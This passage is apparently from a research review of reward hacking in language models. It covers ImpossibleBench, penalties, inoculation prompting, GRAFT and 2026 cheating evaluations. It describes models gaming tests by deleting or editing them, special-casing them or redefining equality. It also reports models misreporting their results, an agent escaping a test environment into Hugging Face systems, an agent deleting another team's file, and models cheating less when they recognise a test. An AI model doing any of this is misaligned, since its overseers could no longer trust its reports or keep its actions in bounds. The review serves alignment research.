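*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a test requires a wrong answer. In another, two tests require different answers for the same input. The model's instructions are to follow the written task and to stop if the tests are flawed, so any model that passes has cheated.

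When one test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9 per cent of short programming problems. Models deleted or edited tests, wrote special cases for them, redefined equality between values, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

Honest work can't pass these tests, so this is purely a case where the exploit scores higher. The benchmark also measures the behavior of finished models and involves no training, so it can't show whether a model learned to cheat because cheating was safe, because it got more reward, or because honest attempts were rare.

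Its results do show how much behaviour can change while the tests stay the same. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92 per cent of cases under looser instructions and in 1 per cent under the strictest ones. Under the strictest instructions, o3 still cheated in 33 per cent of cases. On software projects with contradictory tests, letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

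### What would honest work have earned?

None of these experiments shows a policy settling on an exploit when honest work would have earned more proxy reward. To find such a case, researchers would have to train a second policy to work honestly and then score its outputs with the flawed grader. Measuring only true reward isn't enough, because true reward can fall in all three payoff cases.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes close to this design. It trains a four-billion-parameter policy on flawed checkers while an exact checker scores every output, and compares the result with a control trained on the exact reward. One flawed checker lowered true reward in every replication run, significantly in most, and another led to even more hacking. Running the control's outputs through the same flawed checkers would complete the comparison. If the control scored higher on a flawed checker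 than the policy trained on it, that would be a clear example of the conjecture.

The experiment with hints also doesn't measure what honest work would have earned. The best candidate is still the programming model from Agarwal and colleagues that declined nearly every task, although risk dominance can't explain that result.

### Changing the reward

Remedies can also serve as tests, because each one changes a different part of training. For one remedy, Khalifa and colleagues took the Qwen model that had seen the hacks in fine-tuning and set the reward for a hack to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. A real solution still earned 1 and a failure 0.

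The model trained without those hacks had solved 78 per cent of the puzzles, so honest work could earn about 0.78, less than the original reward for a hack but more than any of the reduced rewards. Under ordinary optimisation, the model should therefore hack under the original reward and mostly work honestly under all three penalties. Risk dominance compares the options at even odds, where an honest attempt earns only 0.5, so it still favours a hack worth 0.75.

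Hacking fell below 20 per cent at every penalty, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Larger penalties worked better. Ordinary optimisation can also explain the hacks that remained, because on a puzzle the model can't solve, a hack still earns more than a failure. If the model could recognise the 22 per cent of puzzles it would fail, its best policy would be to hack those and solve the rest.

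This is the clearest evidence against the conjecture, but it is not decisive. The penalties were in place from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model hardly ever hacked, so the run may have started in the basin of honest work. Applying the same penalties to the model that already hacked 96 per cent of the time would directly test whether hacking persists. The policies that stayed stuck in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues don't answer this question, because their outputs had lost variety.

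Penalising one exploit can also lead a model to learn another. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the Countdown puzzles with a monitor that detected only tests rewritten to pass trivially. When they penalised these rewrites, Qwen3-8B stopped making them but learned to remove the rule that each number may be used only once. It removed the rule in about 26 per cent of its outputs, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

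Another of their environments shows the same effect in a tiny model, which received a reward of 1 for answering a simple question correctly and an extra 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor missed only "indeed", and with a penalty for the other three, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. In both environments, the model learned the behaviour that earned the highest reward after the penalty, as ordinary optimisation predicts.

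The success of the audits by Moya and colleagues supports the view that a tie leaves training free to go either way.

### Changing what the policy tries

Filtering the fine-tuning data kept the Qwen model from hacking without changing the reward. Hu and colleagues' synthetic documents also shifted hacking rates in some models under an unchanged reward. These results support explanations based on the policy's starting point, and they don't require risk dominance, because a policy can't be reinforced for an exploit it never samples.

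The opposite can happen when an exploit gets into the training data of a later model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from a nonprofit that studies AI risk, recounts a case from OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, which passed on the habit, and several of the new models became fixated on creatures.

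*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also leaves the task reward unchanged, but adds a regulariser, an extra term that constrains how training changes the model. Without the regulariser, 49.8 per cent of responses from a model trained on coding tasks contained a wrong solution and a model-written test function that always passed. The regulariser suppressed this exploit while keeping the gains in accuracy. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning samples the exploit less often with the regulariser, and so has fewer chances to reinforce it.

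Telling the model not to cheat is less dependable. Khalifa and colleagues tried a milder and a stricter warning in the training prompt. Hacking fell quickly, but so did honest performance. The model solved only about 40 per cent of the puzzles with the milder warning and ended up solving none with the stricter one. A policy can therefore hack less without getting better at honest work.

### Inoculation prompting

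In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to use the exploit during training and remove that instruction afterwards. The idea is that training then reinforces exploiting when told to, which need not carry over to ordinary prompts.

Khalifa and colleagues told two Qwen models that they could override the test. Both did so nearly 100 per cent of the time in training, but almost never after the instruction was removed. The reward and behaviour during training were as expected from ordinary optimisation. The result shows that what a model learns from the same reward can depend on the prompt, which a payoff table doesn't represent.

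With this method, honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered, probably because a model that always hacks gets little practice at the puzzles. In experiments by Ward and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. It did as well as their own method in a version of the task where only half of the prompts allowed hacks.

Putting the same message in training documents seems to work less well than putting it in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it on coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. A general belief that hacking is acceptable may therefore have less effect on what a model learns from training than an explicit instruction in the prompt.

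### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), adds two small sets of parameters to a model, one meant for wanted behaviour and the other for unwanted behaviour. The model uses both sets to produce outputs. If a monitor flags an output as a hack, the update changes only the second set. Otherwise, it changes both. After training, the developers delete the second set.

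The monitor never affects the reward in the main version of the method, so the policy has no incentive to hide from it. The researchers also train the first set by itself on separate coding problems without loopholes, to make sure it works alone.

One experiment tested GRAFT on the Countdown puzzles with the monitor that catches only trivial tests. The model, which had been fine-tuned on data containing hacks, hacked 4.7 per cent of the time at the start.

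| Training method | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| Penalty for detected hacks | About 26%, by removing the rule on numbers |
| Both sets updated on every output, then one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38%, with trivial tests |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Nearly zero |

After the deletion, the model's puzzle solve rate in a version without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The GRAFT results are averages over eight runs.

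Before the deletion, the policy exploited the grader much as expected from ordinary optimisation. It did not switch to undetected hacks, and Ward and colleagues suggest this was because the detected ones already earned the full reward. This matches what happens when several exploits earn the same reward and the most common one displaces the rest. Penalising that exploit removes its reward, so others can replace it.

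That can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked when the model trained on a fixed set of examples and did no exploring. Ward and colleagues used it to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, with only a fifth of the hacks labelled. When a prompt encouraged the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. The model before fine-tuning cheated on about 30 per cent, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. They ran each method only once, and most methods gave low cheating rates without the encouragement.

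Two other mechanisms could contribute, though the evidence for either is limited. The parameters for unwanted behaviour may already make undetected hacks likely, so that those hacks cause smaller updates to other parameters. Or the updates from undetected hacks may mostly strengthen features that the parameters for unwanted behaviour already contain. Both mechanisms concern where training stores a behaviour and don't involve a safer equilibrium.

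GRAFT can also fail when the policy explores too little. In some settings, the policy came to produce only hacks during training, which left no honest outputs to reinforce. GRAFT also depends on labels from a monitor. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related method that needs no labelled hacks from the training environment. It suppressed about 63 per cent of hacking, while methods with labels suppressed nearly all of it.

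### How often do current models cheat?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

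In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report is almost certainly the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan released a few days earlier. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

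InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 per cent of the time. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a roughly 9-gigabyte file that another team was still using.

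Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment that gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent.

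On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, and it still exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice describes the findings as tentative.

In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits changes that range from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. These changes affect both the starting policy and the reward, so the lower rate can't show how much each contributed.
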